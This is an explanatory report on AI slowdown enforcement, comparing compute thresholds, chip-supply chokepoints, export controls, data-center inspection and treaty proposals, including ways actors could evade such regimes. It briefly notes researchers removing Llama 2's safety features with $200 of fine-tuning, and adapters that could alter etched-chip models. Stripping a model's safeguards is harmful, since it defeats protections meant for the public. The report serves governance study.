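# Where an AI slowdown could be enforced: chip factories, cloud providers, data centers, developers and treaty bodies

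## What would a slowdown have to control, and what makes a point of control hold?

An AI slowdown is any policy that deliberately holds back the building of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems. It might be a complete pause, a ceiling on the size of new systems, or a requirement that developers get a license before building systems above a set size. Supporters usually point to risks that grow with capability, such as help with biological weapons or systems that pursue goals nobody gave them. To be binding, a slowdown needs an enforcement point, a place where somebody can check what is going on and stop it. The candidates are the factories that make AI chips, the trade in those chips, the cloud companies that rent them out, the data centers that house them, AI developers, and treaty bodies. An enforcement point is a chokepoint when so few actors run it that others can hardly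 go around it.

Most proposals settle on limiting computing power, or compute, and on limiting it at one particular stage in the life of an AI system.

### Training and inference

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, specialized chips process enormous quantities of text, images or code and adjust the weights step by step until the network predicts its data well. Inference is the use of the trained network, as when a chatbot answers a question. Most of the specialized chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies first designed to render graphics.

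Training a frontier model takes far more equipment than running it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts training at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs and running the same model at a single cluster of only a few. The model's weights are a file, which Barnett puts at about one terabyte for the top openly published models, small enough to fit on a drive sold in shops. Ordinary training spreads copies of that file over many chips and saves intermediate versions along the way, so a developer who agreed to destroy a model could not prove to a rival government that no copy survived.

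This asymmetry is the main reason for limiting training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for doing so, arguing that rules on the use of AI would not be enough by themselves. Authorities cannot find every computer that runs a copy of a model, least of all after someone has stolen or published the weights. The harm can also spread beyond the place where the model runs, since a user could design a pathogen with its help and send the design elsewhere as a document. Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model would require a government to watch every small cluster able to run it, and that it would be far easier never to train the model. A limit on training also has a political advantage, because people could keep using the systems they already have, and Sastry and colleagues estimated that inference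 already took up most AI compute.

The line between training and inference is less clear than it was. Developers now get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which a limit on training doesn't prevent. Barnett accepts that the line may blur, but argues that reaching dangerous capabilities this way might still take clusters large enough that inspectors would be monitoring them. A model able to do AI research is a harder case, because its owner could discover better training methods through inference alone. A training limit is therefore most useful if it takes effect before such a model exists.

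### How much compute a training run takes

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An outsider who knows roughly what hardware a developer used can estimate the total with a formula that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues set out:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × training time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest waiting for memory or for one another. *Estimation*, the guide to the research institute Epoch AI's database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs.

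Nvidia's H100 is a data-center chip that has become the field's standard measure of computing power (hence "H100-equivalents"). Each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them reach 10¹⁹, or 3.5 × 10¹⁸ at 35 percent utilization. Over 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds, they would perform roughly 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is close to the estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ that Sastry and colleagues use for GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. At the cloud prices they assume, renting the chips for a run of that size would have cost about $100 million. The estimate is shaky because it rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and the duration. Epoch AI puts it in its least precise class, which allows for an error of about thirtyfold in either direction.

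The developer knows the number of operations more accurately because it can calculate them directly from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A rule still has to specify how to count them. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes that some software counts a combined multiplication and addition as one operation, while chip makers usually count two. That difference could put the same run above or below a legal threshold.

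The formula implies that chips and time substitute for each other, so 1,000 H100s would need about two and a half years to do the same work, and 100 would need about twenty-five. A compute threshold, the level above which a rule bans, licenses or monitors training, can therefore refer either to the total FLOP of a run or to the speed of a cluster. The total bears on how capable the model becomes, but an inspector cannot measure it by visiting a building. The inspector can count the chips there, and their number limits how much training anyone could finish in a given time.

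The largest training runs also now use much more compute than the worked example. According to Epoch AI, Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the trend pointed to about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Under the assumptions above, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days takes about 37,000 H100s.

### Why regulators look to compute

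Sastry and colleagues named four properties that make compute easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI.

Computing power is detectable. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and its building needs permits and a large grid connection. Computing power is also excludable, because a chip can do only so much work at once and whoever holds it can cut off another user by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and look up their speed. A few firms also dominate the key steps of its supply chain, from the machines that print chip patterns to the factories that use them.

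The authors rated the other ingredients, and the trained model that comes out at the end, on the same scale:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

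These ratings are judgments, not measurements, and several of the people who made them worked at OpenAI, but the reasoning is mostly sound. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy almost for free once it is published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Skilled people are few, but no official can measure what they know, and a free society limits how far it may control where they work and what they think about. The trained model gets its one high rating because very few organizations can produce it, which helps a regulator only until somebody copies it.

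The four properties weaken as the amount of compute shrinks. A few chips in an office will go unnoticed, and some worrying work needs little more. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, two orders of magnitude less than GPT-4. They also cite researchers who used $200 and one GPU to strip the safety features from a version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were public. Limits on compute suit dangers that come from a small number of very large models. For dangerous models below that scale, governments need other tools.

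### Three tasks for any regime

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of enforcing a threshold set by one or more governments into three tasks.

- Preventing escape means that no monitored facility breaks the rules. Inspectors, cameras and devices on the chips all serve this task, and shutting the facility down is the last resort.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means that newly made chips end up in monitored facilities, if there are enough of them to matter.
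- Detecting hidden capacity means finding chips that already exist and that nobody has reported.

A declared facility is a data center that its owner has reported to the authorities, and a hidden facility is one that nobody has reported.

The tasks depend on one another. If every new chip reaches a monitored site, inspectors have to search only for hidden chips that already existed when the regime began. If that search fails, they see only what owners choose to show them, however good the cameras are. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for international agreements and found much more in them about preventing escape than about acquisition or detection.

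Koopmanschap and Barten also introduce the idea of a breaking point, the facility size or threshold level below which an enforcement measure stops working. Breaking points matter because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a regulator who wants to keep that capability out of reach must lower the threshold year after year. Inspectors can check chips one by one at any threshold, though at greater expense. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, since a small data center looks like any other commercial building. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out law, commercial resistance and what a state would do after catching a violator, any of which could cause enforcement to fail sooner.

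How much a falling threshold weakens enforcement depends on the aim of the slowdown. Stopping everyone from ever reaching a fixed level of capability gets harder over time. Holding back whoever is in front is more feasible, because as long as more compute still produces better models, the leaders will be the few actors with the most chips, and Sastry and colleagues argue that regulators can monitor those few. Proposals often mix the two aims.

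People who want to avoid a limit have four main routes. Smugglers can get chips to buyers barred from having them. A company can offshore the work by renting or building capacity in a country where the chips are legal and the rules don't apply. Distributed training can split one run across several sites, each small enough to stay under a limit on cluster size, and connect them with ordinary network links. A secret project can train its model in a hidden facility, most plausibly with government backing.

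### US export controls as a test case

No government has yet enforced an AI slowdown, so the closest evidence about these routes comes from the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Export controls require companies to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US controls on chips. In October 2022 it barred sales to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the machines for making them. It revised the rules a year later. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) describes the purpose as hampering China's ability to develop frontier models. The controls also target other countries. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, counts 22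 countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. BIS can also add up the TPP of all the chips in a data center. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license once a foreign data center gives a company from one of the listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a TechCrunch calculation that this is about 750 H100s. By the formula above, 750 H100s would produce about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days, a thirteenth of the amount in the worked example.

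That rule exists because of offshoring. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. BIS (2026) now presents the change as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. The rule against renting came four years after the first chip controls, which shows anyone planning a slowdown that a control on who may own chips can leave open who may use them.

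Export controls are an imperfect comparison because BIS is trying to deny chips to particular countries, while American companies remain free to train models as large as they like. A slowdown would also have to bind those companies in the United States, where Barnett places the majority of AI chips and where export licenses don't apply. The controls therefore provide evidence about the second of Koopmanschap and Barten's tasks, preventing uncontrolled acquisition, but little about inspecting declared data centers. They are also one country's policy, and the countries they target never agreed to them and have no reason to help enforce them. Under a treaty, member states would at least have promised to police their own companies, though many more companies would have a motive to cheat.

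The American effort has also been uneven. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chip exports. The next administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme and formally withdrew it in the November 2026 rule. Where chips have slipped through, the government's indecision about how hard to try to stop them may be partly to blame.

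## Where would each proposed slowdown be enforced?

Most draft treaties for slowing AI would limit chips and the data centers that hold them. Proposals written for the United States alone tend to rely on auditors inside the AI companies instead. Some of the most widely discussed documents of 2026 call for a slower pace but don't specify where to enforce it.

### Limits on chips and data centers

Barnett co-wrote the strictest design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require its officials to approve and monitor any above 10²². Owners could keep chips outside monitored sites only in groups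 of 16 H100s or fewer, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices. Intelligence services and police would look for existing chips, officials would track new ones from the factory, and inspectors would at first have constant access to the machines.

The limit in this draft would apply in data centers, and the controls on factories and trade are meant to ensure that chips end up there. The draft would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. Counting chips cannot reveal such research, so enforcement would rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

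*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that relies more on enforcement in the chip itself. Changes to the hardware would cap how much computing a chip can do, stop it from running without a valid license, or limit how many other chips it can work with. A registry and checks on buyers would trace chips through the supply chain, while export controls and production quotas would limit how many are made and who gets them. The paper gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a first ceiling.

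They compare these technical, tracing and legal measures to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to collapse if one is missing. The technical measures are the weakest. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded how ready various measures are. They put controls built into chips in the lowest class, for technology without working prototypes, and gave data center inspections and the tracking of chip shipments their highest grade.

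Two other plans would allow much larger models. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a license above 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues want a treaty to hold off superintelligence for twenty years, enforced by licensing developers, checking cloud companies' customers and sending inspectors to data centers. Aguirre relies mainly on hardware controls. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, only his has no on-site inspectors, so it depends heavily on the technology that Barnett and colleagues consider least ready.

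A government could also enforce a limit before the chips are running. Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which would be enforced at the factories. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would place a moratorium on data centers, enforced at the building site. The bill would also ban exporting advanced US chips to countries without comparable laws, according to his office's summary, which a reader quoted in the discussion of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Stopping production or construction would leave developers free to train on the chips they already have.

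### AI 2040 and its Plan A

Plan A is the policy at the center of *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the research group AI Futures Project in July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan on the Effective Altruism Forum, the deal would begin with those two countries and later include every country with a major AI program or a part of the chip supply chain. With no global regulator, each government would police its own companies, and the other governments could verify what it was doing.

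Verification takes place mostly in data centers. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI sits in sites large enough for their owners to declare. Monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new site. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), an unsigned news summary, gives the tracked share as 98.5 percent. It also says that the technology would take one or two years to develop, and that the plan assumes nobody can build up untrackable compute for about ten years.

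Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, so the untracked 1.5 percent is about 300,000 chips. If one group gathered them all, and they performed like H100s, it could carry out about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in ninety days. That is more than the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025. Anyone is unlikely to collect every untracked chip, but Plan A can tolerate a leak of this size. It argues that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects, which keep growing in its story. That argument does not help a treaty meant to hold everyone below a fixed level of capability.

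In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the claim that verification would be "trustless", because each government would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring devices, and the inspectors. He also notes that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist. Incomplete declarations are harder to fix than missing equipment, because even better monitors would not be installed on chips that their owners left off the list.

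Plan A and the MIRI draft also differ on research. The draft would prohibit some research, whereas Plan A would slow research and require that the ideas be public. One reader of the announcement objected that researchers might then publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which rules on large data centers would not catch. Another replied that if the method were kept secret, the US and Chinese governments would both know it and could each run it unseen.

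### Limits on developers

Proposals that cover only the United States usually place enforcement at the developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls for legislation on testing, independent evaluators inside companies and speed limits, but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers four options that outside auditors would enforce. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Auditors can check how a known company divides its compute, but they can't check a project that no known company runs.

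### Proposals that leave the place open

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. As Lifland and colleagues quote it, the signers asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" that would make it possible to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do AI research. The request doesn't specify the tools or where they would be used.

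In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The recommendations cover seven areas, including transparency, diplomacy and technology for verifying agreements, and would prepare for a slowdown without starting one. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, which has yet to be defined, companies would get incentives to move resources away from the most dangerous work. Developers are therefore the likely enforcement point, though there is no limit to enforce yet.

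In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. He distinguishes three approaches, which he would combine in sequence: input limits, which reduce the compute or other resources going into AI development; safety gates, which block further development until a developer meets set standards; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. Enforcing an input limit requires checking what a company does with its compute, and Leicht thinks such limits are fairly easy to game. A safety gate needs a tester with the authority to refuse approval, and a speed limit needs a measure of progress that developers can't manipulate. All of these checks would fall mainly on developers.

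Model releases are easy to observe, but rules that only delay them do not slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out.

These writers also disagree about how soon enforcement could start. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could require pacing today with essentially no preparation. Leicht considers most methods almost unworkable today, and Fist and colleagues say their preferred strategy will be impossible without preparation. Much of the disagreement is over how crude a rule they would accept. The simplest option from Lifland and colleagues is a temporary pause, which could, for example, require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers. Leicht lists nearly the same rule among the blunt measures he fears politicians will turn to.

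The table sorts the proposals by enforcement point. For the four with compute ceilings, the figures are as Koopmanschap and Barten record them.

| Enforcement point | Proposal | Banned | Licensed or monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Production moratorium, Barnett and colleagues | Making new AI chips | Not specified |
| Construction and chip exports | Sanders's data center bill | New data centers; chip exports to countries without comparable laws | Not specified |
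| Data centers | Draft agreement, Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Training above 10²² FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s |
| Data centers | Plan A, AI Futures Project | Going beyond "human-genius-level" models, for a time in the mid-2030s | About 99 percent of AI compute |
| Chip hardware and chip trade | Compute Pause Button, Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | No level set |
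| Chip hardware and developers | *Keep the Future Human* | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP; clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP; clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Data centers, cloud companies and developers | *A Narrow Path* | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP; clusters above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP; clusters above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
| Developers | Domestic rules from Amodei, Lifland and colleagues, and Larsen and Dean | Varies | Development work inside companies |
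| None yet; developers later | Recommendations of Fist and colleagues | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| None fixed; mainly developers by implication | Three types of pacing, Leicht | No level set | No level set |
| None named | Pacing the Frontier letter | Nothing | Nothing |

### How many sites each ceiling brings in

The proposed ceilings differ widely. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, used twenty times as much compute as the MIRI draft would allow and twice as much as the Compute Pause Button's example. Grok 4 used about 500 times the first limit and 50 times the second. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even some models below the frontier exceed their limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they put at about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. They chose a low number because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. A ceiling of 10²⁷ would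 allow a run twice the size of Grok 4's, but training runs have kept growing since 2025, so newer models may already have reached it.

Each ceiling corresponds to a size of data center. Under the assumptions used earlier for GPT-4, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in ninety days takes about 370 H100s, 10²⁵ takes about 3,700 and 10²⁷ about 370,000. A developer willing to wait a year needs about a quarter as many.

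Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. As long as a training run has to fit in one place, inspectors enforcing only a ban at 10²⁷ could concentrate on the largest sites in the first group. For a ban at 10²⁴, they would have to extend inspections to the second group, and a ban at 10²⁵ falls somewhere between. The number of AI sites could be much lower than these estimates because many of the data centers hold no AI chips, but the estimate probably misses some sites in China and sites that companies run for their own use.

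The licensing threshold affects the enforcement workload more than the ban does. *A Narrow Path* requires a license for any cluster that can perform 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 100 H100s. This covers roughly as many sites as a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would, although the plan's actual ban is at 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's licensing threshold is about 1,000 H100s.

The upper speed limit in *A Narrow Path*, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, is also much stricter than its ban on total compute above 10²⁷ FLOP. At 35 percent utilization, a cluster at that speed limit would need more than four years to match Grok 4's training compute and about nine years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster at Aguirre's limit, which is ten times higher, would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about eleven months. Inspectors can check a speed limit by counting chips, so the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is easier to check than the total compute ban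 and is also the rule that would constrain developers.

The MIRI draft would apply to clusters as small as a couple of servers. Sixteen H100s running continuously would pass the draft's monitoring level of 10²² FLOP in about three weeks, but would need more than five years to reach the ban threshold. Somebody with an unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore evade the approval rule, but could not break the ban in any useful time. Moving small owners' chips into monitored sites would leave inspectors with fewer places to watch every day, but an owner could still hold some chips back in almost any building with room and power for a few servers.

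All of these numbers would grow as training methods improved. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise their ceiling, which it could lower whenever a new model matched earlier performance with less compute. Each tenfold cut in the ceiling would extend the rules to clusters a tenth of the size.

### What the review of eight proposals found

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed the four proposals that set compute ceilings and four studies of verification methods that set none. Koopmanschap also co-wrote the Compute Pause Button. The review's tables sort the measures by task, with 56 entries for measures against escape from monitored sites, 34 for measures against uncontrolled acquisition and 30 for measures to find hidden capacity.

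That ranking partly reflects how the reviewers drew their categories, since they split measures against escape into 15 types and measures for finding hidden capacity into only eight. The average type of measure appears in just under half of the proposals for both of those tasks, but in about 39 percent for acquisition, which is the weakest area by this count. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations and six would track production. Only three would inspect chip factories, and only the MIRI draft and the Compute Pause Button would cap production or control exports of the machines that make chips. Most of the proposals would record where new chips go, but few include strong measures to prevent them from being diverted.

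Coverage of hidden capacity is more uneven than the average suggests. Six proposals would use satellites, and five would protect whistleblowers. The reviewers found no measures for detecting hidden capacity in the Compute Pause Button or *Keep the Future Human*. Both plans rely on controls built into chips. Hardware sold before the rules began would lack those controls, so an owner who did not declare older chips would face little risk of detection under either plan.

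The review's individual entries deserve some caution. For example, it shows no registry of chip locations for the Compute Pause Button, although Al Ramiah and colleagues list a global compute registry and location checks after sale. The review also includes only proposals that describe enforcement in detail, all from 2024 and 2025, so its tables leave out the Pacing the Frontier letter and the domestic plans that followed it.

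## Can AI chips be stopped at the factory?

Most of the draft treaties would have officials track new chips from the factory to a monitored data center. If production stopped, there would be no new chips to track. The LessWrong post *We need a hardware moratorium now* calls a hardware halt the only measure that can address AI risk, because it acts on the one physical chokepoint in the supply chain and limits open models as well as closed ones. Chip production is a real chokepoint, but a halt would not affect chips already sold, and China may be able to make its own.

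### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, with 74 percent of the market for inference chips according to *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), a survey by the Chinese business site Huxiu. Google, AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei also design AI chips. The American companies send their designs as files to outside manufacturers, which makes the design step a poor place to enforce a slowdown.

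The manufacturer uses light to print the circuits in layers onto thin discs of very pure silicon called wafers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, a campaign page with figures from 2024, puts the price at $200 million each. An op-ed in Mint by three Berkeley professors says each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors.

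TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the logic die busy. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM in quantity. In the last step, advanced packaging, a plant mounts the die and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative that matches its scale or its yield, the share of finished chips that work.

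In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation. Inspectors at a logic factory would therefore have to pick out AI dies from a much larger flow of parts for phones, computers and other products, while at the packaging lines nearly everything is already for AI.

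| Step | Who holds it | What a halt there would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | Little, since designs are files |
| EUV machines | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | Future factories; existing machines would keep printing |
| Advanced logic | TSMC, almost all | AI chips and many other products |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Almost entirely AI chips |
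| Advanced packaging | TSMC, dominant | Almost entirely AI chips |

### Ways to limit production

A production cap would limit how many AI chips, or how much total processing performance, factories could ship each year. Governments could enforce it most precisely through memory and packaging, but a rule written around those parts would miss some chips. For example, AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that the American company Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the same silicon, and that this chip can train models. The cap would therefore have to apply to what the finished chip can do.

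Inspectors could check a cap on chip output by comparing the numbers of wafers started, dies that passed testing, memory stacks delivered and finished chips shipped. A manufacturer hiding extra output would have to falsify all four counts consistently. Inspectors could also examine the masks, the master patterns used to print chips, because each chip design needs its own set.

Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly. A ban on new sales leaves every installed machine running, so it mainly limits expansion. Withholding spare parts and maintenance also affects existing factories, but only as their equipment wears out. According to PauseAI, ASML's EUV machines have remote kill switches, meant mostly for use if Taiwan is invaded. Using them would be much quicker than waiting for machines to break down, but ASML would have to agree or its government would have to compel it.

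Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory whose output officials cannot track. MIRI's draft treaty shows how a shutdown could be verified. Its article on chip use, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VII*, requires owners to power off any chips that officials can't check, and inspectors confirm in person that the chips stay off. This would be easier at chip factories because there are so few of them. MIRI's companion page *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that states could monitor all the relevant facilities with minimal impact on consumer hardware. That is plausible if the halt applies to packaging and memory, but much less so if it closes whole logic factories.

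### How long a halt would take to bite

A halt in chip production would leave the chips already in use running. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips, which can be used to estimate how long the existing chips would keep running.

Suppose the stock of AI chips has been tripling every year, close to Epoch AI's estimates of recent growth, and each chip works for six years, about as long as large cloud companies take to write off their servers. Two-thirds of the chips would then be less than a year old at the halt, and eight-ninths less than two years old. About 96 percent of the stock would still be working three years later. That share would fall to 89 percent after four years and two-thirds after five, and the last chips would stop after six. If chips lasted only four years, the same decline would come two years sooner, but owners who couldn't buy replacements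 would probably keep old chips running longer than they do now.

Training capacity would therefore stay near today's high level for three or four years. The statistician William Fithian, one of the op-ed's three authors, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship model. The world's stock of chips equals about 200 such fleets. The chips differ in power and belong to many owners, so nobody could use them all at once, but a large developer could still train bigger models by moving chips from inference.

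A halt to chip production would slow the growth of capability immediately. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, effective compute grows ninefold a year, because the stock of compute and the efficiency of methods each triple. A halt would reduce that to threefold. At the high end, growth would fall from 180-fold to 60-fold, which is hardly a slowdown. Methods might also improve more slowly, because researchers would have to compete for a fixed number of chips to run their experiments.

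On the same assumptions, the stock would grow from 20 million chips to 60 million during a year of negotiation. Timing matters even more if buyers expect a ban, because they would have reason to order more chips before it starts. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile compute to keep some unmonitored capacity. A temporary cap on production during the talks would do more good than a stricter ban a year later.

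### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and his two co-authors on the op-ed, published a working paper that also tries to deal with the old chips. Under their plan, which they call a hardwired pause, factories would switch from training-capable chips to inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Meanwhile inspectors would check that the old chips weren't used for training until they were retired, which would happen as replacements arrived. The researchers imagine the pause lasting about ten years, with the United States and China both taking part and preferably other countries too.

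The two kinds of chip differ because training requires operations that running a model does not. A chip running a model passes data through the weights in one direction and reads off the result. In training, it also works backward from each error to find how every weight should change, then updates the weights and shares them with thousands of other chips. A chip that can't perform those extra operations efficiently is nearly useless for training. The philosopher Wesley Holliday, another co-author, says such chips could also accept only models approved as meeting safety standards.

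Existing inference chips are only a partial step toward chips that can't train AI models. Google now makes one version of its processor, the TPU 8t, for large-scale training and another, the TPU 8i, for inference. The TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and its designers wanted speed and had no reason to make training impossible. Regulators therefore couldn't treat a chip as inference-only just because its maker sells it for inference.

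The strictest design etches a model's weights into the silicon, so the chip can't run a different model or train one. A Toronto startup, Taalas, sells a card that does this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The chip needs no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, and TSMC makes it on an older process. Taalas claims it produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, though AI Central found no independent test.

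That would help with smuggling. David Krueger, a co-author of the working paper, writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that inference-only chips couldn't advance the frontier even if someone stole them or smuggled them abroad. Officials tracking chips after sale would then have to worry mainly about older chips.

The plan also avoids a problem with pauses that restrict only training. Chip production continues under such a pause, so developers can catch up quickly when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models the effects of a pause on risk, cites warnings from the AI Futures Project and the philosopher Nick Bostrom about this compute overhang. With the stock tripling every year, a two-year training pause would end with nine times as many chips as it began with, while a hardwired pause would add no chips that could be used for training.

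### Objections to the hardwired pause

One technical objection is that etched chips hold only small models. At four bits per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about four gigabytes and fills an 815-square-millimeter chip. The top open models are about one terabyte, so a single copy would need about 250 such chips. That is feasible for a company whose many users can share the copy, and a finer process would reduce the number of chips, but no one has shown it working at that scale. Cost has been another barrier, because an etched chip is obsolete as soon as a better model appears. The op-ed argues that a pause would remove this problem, since frontier models would no longer change every few months.

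Etched weights also don't completely fix a model's behavior. The Taalas chip has room for adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model for a particular use. Someone has to train the adapters elsewhere, but this takes little hardware. Researchers showed this by stripping the safety features from Llama 2 for $200. Approving the etched model would not by itself guarantee how people used it.

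*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that developers can bring a model trained below 10²⁵ FLOP up to frontier performance through inference alone, for example by sampling many answers or connecting it to other software. Widespread fast, cheap inference chips would make that easier. The working paper relies on the list of approved models to address this, so much depends on the people who test them. If they approved even one dangerous model, factories could make the hardware to run it.

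While old chips are still in use, inspectors would rely partly on software that tells training from inference by how a chip behaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to distinguish as their designs converge. This is a problem for monitoring old chips and for any new chip that prevents training through software alone, but not for etched chips.

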